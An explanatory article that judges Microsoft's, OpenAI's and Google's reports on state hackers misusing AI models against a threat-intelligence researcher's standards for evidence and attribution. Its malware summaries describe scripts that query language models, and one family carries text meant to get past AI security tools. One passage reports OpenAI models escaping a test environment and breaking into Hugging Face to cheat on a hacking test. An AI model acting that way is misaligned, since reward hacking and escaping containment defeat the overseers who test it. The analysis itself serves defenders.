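# Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade on AI companies' reports of state hackers using their models

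## Who Guerrero-Saade is and what he expects of a threat report

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who goes by JAGS, is a malware researcher at SentinelLABS, the research group of the American security company SentinelOne. He works in threat intelligence, where analysts use evidence to work out who is attacking computer systems, how and why, so that others can defend themselves. He usually studies state actors, hacking groups that work for a government or that researchers judge to do so. The industry also calls them advanced persistent threats, or APTs. For a long time, mostly security firms wrote about such groups. AI companies now also publish misuse reports, such as Microsoft's and OpenAI's since 2024, describing how attackers used the companies' models and how the companies responded. Guerrero-Saade has spent more than a decade writing the kind of report security firms publish, and criticizing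 in print how often such reports go wrong.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade came to security from philosophy. According to the biography for his conference talk *Threat intelligence brokerage revisited*, he specialised in philosophical logic, advised Ecuador's government on cybersecurity and national security, and then became a principal researcher in the Global Research and Analysis Team of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. By 2018 he was at Chronicle, a security company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He later moved to SentinelOne, where he was publishing with his colleague Vitaly Kamluk in April 2026. He spoke on the keynote day of LABScon, SentinelLABS's conference, in 2025. He also co-hosts Security Conversations' weekly podcast *The Three Buddy Problem* with the journalist Ryan Naraine and the malware researcher Costin Raiu, a former Kaspersky colleague.

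SentinelOne sells threat intelligence, so AI companies that give theirs away are to some extent its competitors. They are also its suppliers, because SentinelOne builds products on their models.

### What a threat report contains

A traditional report on a state actor usually starts from the malware. An analyst takes the program apart and explains what it does on a victim's machine, how it hides and how it spreads. This yields indicators of compromise (IOCs), traces such as a file's fingerprint, a domain or a network address that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Analysts also describe the group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), its general methods, such as sending job offers with infected attachments or stealing passwords before touching anything else. TTPs are harder to search for than IOCs but stay useful after the attackers change servers. Most reports describe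 the victims at least by country and industry, and many offer an attribution, the judgment of who is behind the attack, usually with a level of confidence (low, moderate or high).

The research that Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk published in April 2026 is a good example, partly because it leaves some of this out. The blog post, SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), has no byline, but Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a hostile analysis by a Chinese competitor, attributes it to them.

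Several of the most capable hacking groups had built their malware around Lua, a small programming language that lets operators add functions without rebuilding the whole program, and the researchers wanted to find the earliest case. They searched old malware collections for the bytes with which compiled Lua code begins, and found svcmgmt.exe, a Windows program from August 2005. Somebody had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, almost ten years before the researchers found it, and only one engine flagged it. A leftover file path inside the program pointed to a second component, a driver named fast16.sys. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked files from the US National Security Agency, including a list of drivers that the agency's operators might meet on a target machine, with advice on when to back off. The list included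 fast16, with the note "Nothing to see here – carry on".

The driver intercepts programs as Windows reads them from disk and rewrites some of them in memory. It has 101 rules for what to look for and what to put in its place. One piece of inserted code rescales the numbers in three arrays, so that the program returns slightly wrong results. To find the intended targets, SentinelLABS turned the search patterns into YARA rules, a standard format for describing a file's contents so that a scanner can find similar files, and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions, the Chinese structural engineering suite PKPM, and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water.

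Another team can check most of this. The post gives the fingerprint of each component, so anyone with access to a malware repository can fetch the same files, take them apart and look for the 101 rules. Other firms can run the YARA rules over their own collections. The post also lists fingerprints for the candidate target programs, nearly all with build dates. Every dated PKPM file was built after the driver, the latest by more than nine years, so the driver's makers can't have studied these particular builds, though earlier versions may well share the code. An outsider can't repeat the search exactly, because SentinelLABS did not publish the software collection it used.

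People did use the material. Within days, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) separately examined the function that tampers with the physics. In May, SentinelLABS made its rule for spotting target programs more precise and thanked Broadcom's threat hunters for their feedback. In July, it released the databases where its analysts had recorded their reading of the code.

In the post, SentinelLABS identifies no confirmed victim and accuses no government. It describes fast16 as state-level tooling, citing the design of the code and version markings typical of old Unix environments, but gives no formal confidence level. It also says it could not identify all the target programs and asks other researchers for help.

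### The standard in his papers

Guerrero-Saade stated his requirements most plainly in *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2018), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference. He complained about "one-off, non-replicable research", in which a team publishes a report and moves on to the next hot topic, leaving the people the attackers are still targeting with a document that grows more outdated every week. He wrote that others need access to the relevant data to extend the work. They also need to know which piece of data supports which conclusion, because files from the same malware family differ, and the one revealing mistake may be in a single file out of hundreds. The data must also stay open to correction, since domains change hands and groups change their tools.

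He demanded that vendors who sell reports let the buyer's own analysts repeat the work. He did not ask companies to give their data away. By that wording, an AI company that publishes a free report owes its readers less data than a vendor owes its customers, but it has the same duty to tie its conclusions to evidence.

The same paper criticises the word "sophisticated". The word attracts headlines, and it suits a company that wants to present an ordinary breach as unavoidable. Guerrero-Saade wanted analysts to describe what a group does and what its habits suggest about the organisation behind it.

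In *The Ethics and Perils of APT Research* (2015), Guerrero-Saade explained why so many threat reports fall short. He argued that security researchers had drifted into intelligence work and copied only part of a spy agency's process. An agency starts with a customer's question, gathers material, has analysts assess it, decides who should receive which findings, and delivers them. A security company often starts with a stray malware sample and no clear question. It hires its analysts mainly from computer science, so its political analysis is weak. They present hypotheses as fact and treat countries as single actors with predictable motives. Sales, marketing and public relations then decide what happens to the findings.

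Guerrero-Saade argued that public reports provoke the agencies they expose and put researchers and their employers at risk, so he did not recommend publishing more of them. He expected a mature market to deal privately with customers who need to know. But he also saw that a private buyer can't easily tell whether the threat is real, whether the analysis is right, or whether the seller has shared everything it knows, and that sceptical outsiders who might object never see the work.

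Guerrero-Saade proposed three ways to fill the gap. A trusted body could certify vendors, which he considered the weakest option. An independent team, perhaps at a university, could repeat the investigation as a kind of control study, using only the samples, disk images or memory dumps that began it. Or vendors could submit their findings to an automated escrow system that compares them by cryptographic fingerprint, which would show how much of a threat each vendor sees without revealing the contents. He still seems to consider the matter unsettled. *The Ethics and Perils of APT Research*, a later summary on his site Epic Turla, describes validation crises "playing out in front of our eyes to this day".

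Guerrero-Saade is most suspicious of attribution. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), which he wrote with his Kaspersky colleague Brian Bartholomew, reviews the clues that analysts rely on, such as build times, stray words in some language, and reused servers and code, and describes cases in which attackers appeared to have planted them. In November 2012 the Turla group, which most researchers take to be Russian, realised that one of its victims had called in investigators. It installed a rare piece of Chinese malware on the victim's machine and removed its own, and the investigators spent many hours following the false lead. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade concluded that analysts must say when a conclusion is only a hunch, and must ask who needs to know the culprit's name. A government can respond with diplomacy or the law, but a company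 defending its network gains little from knowing which country was responsible.

*Walking in your enemy's shadow* (2017), which he wrote with Raiu a year later, describes a worse problem, which is that intelligence services hack each other. In fourth-party collection, one service breaks into another's operation and takes whatever the other is stealing. It can also take the other's tools and use them to make its own attacks look like the other's. Kaspersky found a backdoor on a server belonging to a group called NetTraveler. The group itself had no use for the backdoor, and somebody else had apparently installed it. In another case, two groups, DarkHotel and ScarCruft, used the same hacked website within two months of each other, and Kaspersky's researchers mistook them for one group.

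Guerrero-Saade and Raiu therefore kept clustering (working out which files and servers belong together) separate from attribution. A private company can cluster with some rigour, but naming the people behind a cluster usually takes evidence from outside computer networks, of the kind an intelligence agency holds. They also had doubts about IOCs. The makers of the ProjectSauron espionage platform changed file names, domains and other traces for every operation, so the indicators from one break-in were of little use in finding the next.

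Guerrero-Saade also expects a report's indicators to be reliable. In Three Buddy Problem's *Episode 47*, from about May 2025, the hosts discussed a report on the Russian group APT28 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had published with many partner agencies. Raiu had tested the report's YARA rules and found that one of them flagged Firefox and Microsoft Edge. Guerrero-Saade called the rules bad and said an expert should have checked them before release. He thought AI could help write such rules, but someone would still have to judge the output. He considered the problem worse because the report was aimed at ordinary companies. A specialist can repair a faulty rule, but a logistics firm sees an official instruction. If the firm ignores the indicators and then suffers a breach, its insurer can use the report against it in court.

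### One intrusion from two positions

None of the four papers deals with AI companies, so applying them to misuse reports takes some inference. But it is easy to apply Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's point that a company's position limits what it can find. A firm with software on the victim's computer sees the malware but not the network traffic, while an internet provider sees the traffic and the victims but no malware. An AI company's telemetry, the data it collects from its own products, is the prompts people send to its model and the accounts they send them from.

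In a hypothetical case, a state actor targets a shipping company. One of the actor's operators opens an account with an AI company, pays with a prepaid card and connects through a service that hides the real network address. The operator asks the model for a polite email about a delayed container. Next, the operator pastes in a script for stealing saved browser passwords. The script keeps crashing, and the model fixes it. The next day the operator asks why a server at a certain address keeps rejecting the script's uploads.

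The AI company has all this word for word, with the times of day, the login addresses and the card details. It can look for other accounts that used the same card, and perhaps find the operator's colleagues. It doesn't know whether anyone opened the email or whether the script ever ran. It learns the shipping company's name only if the operator types it. And if the group switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they use it, the AI company can no longer track the group.

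Two days later the script turns up on an employee's laptop that runs a security vendor's software. The vendor records the file's fingerprint, the program that launched it and the server that received the passwords. It can search its other customers for the same file, and may find more victims. It can't see the account, the card or the questions, and it can't tell that a model helped write the script unless the code contains some trace of it.

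| Question | AI company | Security vendor |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers ask the model? | Has the full text | Cannot know, barring traces in the code |
| Who is behind it? | Has logins, payment data and working hours, some of them false | Infers from tools, servers and targets |
| Who were the victims? | Knows only those the attackers mention | Knows those among its customers |
| Did the attack work? | Knows only if the attackers let it slip | Can often see it on machines it protects |
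| What was the uplift (how much more could they do with the model than without it)? | Sees the help, but not what they would have managed alone | Cannot measure it |

The server address appears in both the prompt log and the vendor's network data. If the AI company publishes it, the vendor can search for it and discover that an intrusion it already knew about involved a model. If the vendor then reports back, the AI company learns that the script worked. If the AI company publishes only a TTP, for instance that a group used its model to debug password-stealing code, far too many of the vendor's files would fit the description.

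Evidence for attribution is harder to share. An AI company is in a similar position to the email providers that Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe, which sometimes see an attacker's own connection because even careful operators forget to hide it. This can be excellent evidence for naming a group, but it comes from customer accounts, which outside researchers can't download from a malware repository and re-examine.

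## Microsoft's and OpenAI's reports since 2024

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state actors had used OpenAI's models, and that the companies had closed the accounts. Microsoft already knew all five groups. Its analysts were tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state actors, along with the servers and online identities each used. When they saw activity from a known group's infrastructure, they passed the details to OpenAI, which could then look for the group's accounts.

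Microsoft therefore identified the groups first and looked at their prompts second. The attribution is fairly strong because it rests on years of earlier work on each group. But the method could only catch groups that Microsoft already knew, and only when they used infrastructure it had already linked to them.

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group also known as APT28, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and asked for help with simple scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group also known as Kimsuky, looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text probably meant for phishing them. It also asked about Follina, an already public flaw in a Windows support tool. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, wrote phishing emails, including one to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had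 built. It also asked how to disable antivirus software.

The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon used the models for scripts, translations and commands an intruder needs after breaking in. Salmon Typhoon mostly used them as a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and other hacking groups. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

Microsoft and OpenAI had seen no significant attacks using the models and no especially new techniques. Microsoft said it was publishing to expose "early-stage, incremental moves".

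A security vendor could do little with the disclosure, which contains no IOCs and doesn't give the number of accounts. Microsoft proposed adding nine TTPs, such as "LLM-supported social engineering", to the public catalogues of attack techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, but two of the labels it applied to the Chinese groups aren't among the nine. Microsoft also calls Salmon Typhoon "sophisticated", the word Guerrero-Saade complained about in 2018, although the group mostly used the models to look things up.

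### SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers

OpenAI then published its own series of reports. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, reports more than 20 operations since January. Most of its case studies deal with covert propaganda and spam from countries including Russia, Iran and Rwanda. Three deal with hackers, and all three of those investigations began with a tip from outside OpenAI.

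In May 2024 a source that OpenAI doesn't name reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached an archive called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut file inside would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while malware called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background, letting the attackers run commands, take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), which reprints the case, gives no separate account of the emails sent to personal addresses.

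Investigators then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts using it too. OpenAI lists twelve examples of what the operators asked. They wanted to find software still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in a widely used logging library. They asked for ways to exploit a prominent car manufacturer's systems, and for help with code that sends text messages to chosen numbers. They also asked which themes would interest government employees, and what to name an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it.

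OpenAI was both the AI company and the target, so it could examine the phishing emails as well as the prompts. It could have shown how the two were connected, but it doesn't say whether the question about attachment names was related to "some problems.zip", or whether the model answered it. It also doesn't say whether anyone warned the carmaker. The case study includes no file fingerprints or server addresses, though it links to earlier research on the group by Proofpoint and other security companies.

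The CyberAv3ngers case is more useful to defenders. Public reporting links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and to attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps. OpenAI cites the compromise of controllers at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, a month later. Such attacks often rely on unchanged default passwords.

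OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) lists 17 of the group's requests. In two of them, the operators asked for the default passwords for a Tridium Niagara device and a Hirschmann industrial router. They also asked which industrial routers are common in Jordan and which electricity companies operate there. Other requests were for a client for Modbus, a protocol for communicating with industrial equipment, and for ways to disguise an Excel macro and copy the Windows file that stores password data.

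OpenAI concluded that the answers offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" that the group could have had without AI. This is easy to believe for the passwords, since anyone can find them in a manual. But it isn't very reassuring, because the group is known for getting into water systems with default passwords, and help it could have found elsewhere can still be dangerous.

The list is more useful as a warning. Earlier reporting had linked the group's targets to Israel, the United States and Ireland, but the prompts pointed to Jordan and Central Europe, and to products the group was not known to target, such as the file-transfer program CrushFTP. A Jordanian utility could act on that information without any indicators of compromise.

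The third group, the Iranian STORM-0817, revealed the most about its work. It was still building its Android spyware and asked ChatGPT to help debug the code. OpenAI published proper IOCs: the names of two Android packages, a domain the group had used for testing and six file paths on its server. The group also seems to have tested a tool for copying Instagram profiles on the account of an Iranian journalist critical of the government. OpenAI says it shared IOCs with industry partners, but doesn't say whether anyone told the journalist.

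### The reports of 2025

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) contains the best example of what a prompt log can add. A partner's tip led to accounts that OpenAI tentatively linked to two North Korean groups, including Emerald Sleet, which had appeared in the 2024 disclosure. If that link is right, the earlier ban did not keep the group away for long. While debugging code for Apple computers, an operator revealed web addresses that hosted the group's programs, which security vendors apparently didn't know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the programs. The report doesn't give the addresses, though, so readers can't look up the malware themselves.

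The February report also describes people who used ChatGPT to invent job applicants, write their CVs and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it to do the work and to explain why they avoided video calls. The pattern matched a scheme that Microsoft and Google had tied to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine where the operators were and saw "only a small portion" of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes similar operators who had begun to automate the CVs. Some of the people posing as applicants may have been contractors in Africa. Microsoft published more research on attackers' use of AI, *AI as tradecraft*, in March 2026.

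The June report covers ten cases, four of them probably Chinese. One is about malware that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, which a Russian speaker had hidden in a fake copy of a tool for video gamers. The developer opened ChatGPT accounts with throwaway email addresses, used each for a single conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned it. OpenAI's detection system still caught the activity, and the company worked with the hosting service to take the malware down. OpenAI's account of how ScopeCreep hides and steals passwords is close to a traditional malware report, but it has no file fingerprints, although samples were on VirusTotal. OpenAI doesn't link the developer to any government.

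It does link other accounts in that report to China, because they used infrastructure related to the groups Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The operators looked up US Special Operations Command and the locations of satellite ground terminals. One researched how to have a model read the results of a network scan, write the next command, and continue from there.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Its October 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has three hacking cases and explains the grounds for attribution more openly than the 2024 reports. One set of Korean-language accounts overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had described, and the language, working hours and topics were all consistent with North Korea. OpenAI still wrote that it could not independently attribute the activity. Guerrero-Saade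 and Raiu drew a similar distinction between clustering and attribution.

OpenAI gives a concrete link for a set of Chinese-language accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. It calls the operators competent but unsophisticated because they discussed the finer points of encrypting their malware's traffic and then used a simple fixed key.

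| Date | Hacking cases | What led OpenAI to them | OpenAI's finding on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Five state actors from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China | Microsoft's tracking | No especially novel technique |
| October 2024 | SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers, STORM-0817 | Outside tips | Limited, incremental help |
| February 2025 | Accounts possibly tied to two North Korean groups | A partner's tip | No novel capability |
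| June 2025 | ScopeCreep; Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda | Its own detection for ScopeCreep; not stated for the others | Nothing particularly novel |
| October 2025 | Russian-speaking criminals; Korean-language and Chinese-language accounts | Not stated | No novel capability |

### Whether the models helped

OpenAI's finding on uplift hardly changed in those 20 months. Its usual test is whether the model gave attackers something they could not have got from public sources. This is narrower than asking how much the model helped, since a hacker who gets an ordinary working script in ten minutes instead of a day has still gained something. OpenAI's own cases point to gains of this kind. The Chinese-language operators in its October 2025 report sought "incremental efficiency" and cared most about speed and about phishing emails that sounded local.

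One could measure this roughly by timing people of similar skill on the same tasks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. OpenAI describes no such test in its hacking cases, and outsiders can't run one on the real tasks because the reports paraphrase the requests and leave out most of the code. Readers therefore have to take the finding on trust, though there are decent reasons to withhold some of the details, since prompts can contain victims' names or working malware.

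The finding is also becoming outdated. In October 2024 OpenAI supported it with an assessment that GPT-4o, one of its models at the time, did not materially advance attackers' ability to exploit real flaws. That argument weakens as newer models replace GPT-4o. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on a hacking test, according to Security Conversations' *OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, reward hacking ethics, benchmarking fast16*.

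Meanwhile, OpenAI's misuse reports had moved to other subjects. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven cases, which cover scams, propaganda and one likely Chinese attempt to approach US officials and policy analysts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is about two Chinese propaganda campaigns. In August, the company exposed a Cambodian scam, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed a fake expert community based in Israel. An October report dealt with Russian and Iranian propaganda. None of these reports is about a hacking group, so they don't show whether "nothing novel" still holds for the models of 2026.

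### Guerrero-Saade's silence, and what the reports omit

Guerrero-Saade has no known comment on Microsoft's 2024 disclosure or OpenAI's misuse reports, though he discusses security news every week and may well have made one. In the Security Conversations episode *A Thousand Agents Walk Into Hugging Face* (2026), Raiu said that OpenAI wrote its technical post-mortem of the Hugging Face break-in for policymakers rather than defenders. Guerrero-Saade was on the episode, but it isn't clear whether he agreed.

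Guerrero-Saade's papers still offer a standard for judging the reports, which is that readers should know which piece of data supports which conclusion. The October 2024 cases fall well short of it, because OpenAI attributes all three groups on the word of a "credible source" and gives readers no way to assess it. The STORM-0817 indicators and the reused email address from 2025 come closer to meeting the standard. OpenAI also says repeatedly that it shared indicators with partners, so some defenders received more than the public did.

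The number of operations OpenAI reports is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because it depends on how many investigators the company employs, which tips arrive and what it chooses to publish. The Washington Times (2024) made a similar point about the October 2024 report, noting that the scale and frequency of misuse were "not fully apparent". Misuse is also hard to detect. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that much of the activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, that most people make for innocent reasons. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour, which are harder to see when an attacker uses each account only once.

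OpenAI rarely says whether an intrusion succeeded or what happened to the victims. It grades the impact of propaganda campaigns, but not of hacking, on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The Russian operation in the October 2026 report was the first it had disrupted at Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That grade doesn't measure how much ChatGPT helped the campaign. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the published material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

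The gap OpenAI discusses most openly is the use of other companies' models. Its reports mention operators using open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model.

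The February 2026 report shows that a refusal can achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

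## Google's reports and what outside researchers find without an AI company's logs

OpenAI often needed a tip from outside before it found a hacking group's accounts, but Google can do more of the investigating itself. It runs the Gemini models, so it has the prompts. It also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for companies, and the file-scanning service VirusTotal. In the hypothetical attack on the shipping company, Google could in principle have the conversation about the crashing script, a copy of the script and the evidence from the employee's laptop.

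Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) didn't yet make much use of this advantage. Like Microsoft a year earlier, Google's analysts started from groups they already tracked and read what those groups had typed. They found state actors from more than 20 countries.

| Country | Groups using Gemini | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Phishing texts, research on defence experts and known software flaws |
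| China | More than 20 | Research on targets, scripts, commands for getting deeper into a network |
| North Korea | Nine | Research on targets, malware code, cover letters for fake job applicants |
| Russia | Three | Rewriting public malware in another language, adding encryption |

Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, the phishing specialists APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. Google doesn't say how many prompts that was. Like OpenAI, it concluded that attackers worked faster but had gained no novel capabilities.

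The Russian groups barely used Gemini, and most of what they did with it looked harmless. Google could only guess why they used it so little. The groups might have been avoiding Western services that could watch them, using Russian models, running models on their own machines, or preferring another Western company's product.

### Malware that calls a model

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a new phase in which attackers have moved beyond productivity gains and are "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Google bases this claim on five malware families, three of which it had seen in real operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, only carries text meant to get it past AI-based security tools. Google also wrote, however, that several groups' use of Gemini still resembled its January findings.

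PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, had the most unusual design of the families but was not ready for use. The Windows script opens a decoy installer, copies itself to the startup folder, and tries to spread through USB sticks and shared network drives. A module called "Thinking Robot" contacts Gemini through its API, the interface for other programs, and requests new code for evading antivirus software. Another version has Gemini rewrite the whole script every hour. Antivirus programs often recognise malware by fixed patterns in the file, so a script that keeps changing would be harder to catch.

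But the author had switched off the function that was supposed to install the new code, and had limited how often the script could call Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's computer or network. Google didn't attribute the script to anyone. The file names suggested ordinary criminals looking for money, so the script isn't evidence about state actors.

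Google doesn't say where it found the samples, but its account comes mostly from reading the script, not from anyone's conversations with Gemini, so outsiders with a copy could check a good deal of it. Google gives no file fingerprints, but it names the functions, one of the lures and the log file where the script saves Gemini's answers, which would help a researcher search for samples. Anyone who found one could see that the update function was disabled, but not whose account the script used, how often it had called Gemini, or whether Gemini's code ever got past an antivirus program. Google was in a position to know at least some of this but doesn't report it.

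PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence. The Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had also reported it, under the name LAMEHUG. The program is disguised as an image generator, but it sends requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through the Hugging Face platform. Qwen returns Windows commands for collecting system information and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands unchecked and sends the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

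Any competent attacker could write those commands by hand. Getting them from the model keeps them out of the file, where a scanner might recognise them, but the program then needs a working connection to the model and an access key. Google thinks the keys were probably stolen.

Researchers can also search for those keys, as Guerrero-Saade's colleagues at SentinelLABS did in work they presented at LABScon in September 2025. Malware that calls a commercial model usually has to carry instructions for the model and an API key, which identifies the account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's keys contain recognisable strings of characters, so the researchers wrote YARA rules to detect them and ran the rules on a year of VirusTotal files. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless, often programs in which a developer had left a key by mistake. The researchers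 also searched for text that looked like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether its purpose was malicious.

SentinelLABS's main discovery was MalTerminal, a Windows program that has GPT-4 write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely, whichever the operator chooses. It calls an OpenAI interface that the company retired in November 2023, so somebody probably wrote it before then, at least a year and a half before Google identified PROMPTFLUX. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. The team also counted 284 different Hugging Face keys in PROMPTSTEAL, which would let that program keep working after the platform cancelled some of them.

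SentinelLABS did all this without access to any AI company's logs, but it depended on VirusTotal, whose collection belongs to Google. The method also misses malware that hackers wrote with a model's help but that doesn't call a model itself, and most of the groups in Google's reports use AI this way.

### Matching prompts to intrusions

Google's combination of sources is most useful when a prompt leads to an attack. In one case from the November report, the Iranian group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script for controlling hacked computers. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the wider campaign but didn't publish them. This case is much like the North Korean one in OpenAI's February 2025 report, except that Google could act on more of the attackers' infrastructure itself.

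Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) shows that research done with a model fed into a real operation, which OpenAI's reports rarely do. A group that Google calls UNC6418, and doesn't attribute to any country, used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google doesn't say whether any of the targets fell for the emails.

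The second example is weaker. The Chinese group TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan. Google saw the group attack similar targets in Pakistan soon afterwards, but not those people. The group may well have used the research, but it may also have been interested in Pakistan for months.

Other state actors had become more ambitious. Google reported in November that APT42 had tried to build a tool that would turn plain questions into searches of personal data, such as finding the owner of a phone number or following someone's travel. By February it was also using Gemini to develop malware, while the North Korean group UNC2970 researched defence companies' jobs and salaries so that it could pose as a recruiter. The Chinese group APT31 used Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Google still had not seen any state actor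 achieve capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

Google does mention VirusTotal when the February report covers HONESTCUE. A single user had uploaded many slightly different versions, perhaps to see which ones antivirus programs would catch, and Google inferred that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and starts another file, then runs that program. Plenty of legitimate software does the same thing. Google concedes that the prompts are not malicious in themselves, so someone reading Gemini's logs would probably pass over them without the malware sample to show what they are for.

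Google published indicators of compromise (IOCs) for this report in a free collection for registered users. This comes much closer to what Guerrero-Saade asked for in 2018, because other researchers can extend the work.

### A flaw that a model may have found

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the company's first case of attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google says criminals planned to use this one on a large scale against a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit gets around the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, but the attacker still needs a valid password. Google warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

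Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had no prompts to examine. It has "high confidence" that they used some model, because the script is full of explanatory comments, has the tidy layout of a textbook example and includes an invented severity score. Those are decent grounds for thinking that a model wrote the script. Google also concludes that a model found the flaw, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because a person could have found it and then had a model write the code. Google adds that the flaw is a logic error of a kind that language models spot better than conventional scanning tools do, but this only makes it plausible that a model found it.

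Style is also easy to imitate. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade warned in 2016 about reading too much into clues that an attacker can plant, and a few chatty comments would be among the easiest to plant. These criminals had no obvious reason to fake them. But Google didn't name the criminals or the software in its report, or include a fingerprint for the script, so other researchers can't easily test its judgment.

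Guerrero-Saade's podcast discussed the case in Episode 98, *The AI-powered 10x patch tsunami has arrived*. The show notes put "AI-written" in quotation marks, which suggests that somebody on the programme, though not necessarily Guerrero-Saade, had doubts.

The May report has more direct evidence on state actors. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, a volume of work that Google considered impractical without AI. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software probably meant to manage a network of relays for hiding where its attacks came from. Google inferred this purpose partly from a setting in the code that sent traffic through three relays, whereas ordinary privacy services typically use one.

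Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hide their real purpose among useless code written by a model. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL still contains the model's comments pointing out which blocks of code do nothing. A security vendor could have found all of this in the files alone.

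### From prompting to autonomy

Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026), is about attackers handing multi-step tasks to AI agents that choose and carry out the steps with little supervision. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes an attack in which intruders broke into a cloud system and, in under six hours, were stealing login details on a large scale. They gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, and it planned and built the operation, scanned for targets and fixed its own errors.

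The state actors in Mitchell's account had not got that far. One Chinese group tried to have Gemini design an agent for testing a network's defences, but according to CyberInsider it never got past trying to build the agent. Another Chinese group experimented with several models to write exploits and phishing emails automatically. A Russian group, UNC5792, tried out models in bots that watched Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Iranian operators used AI to invent people and draft propaganda. Mitchell mentions no North Korean case.

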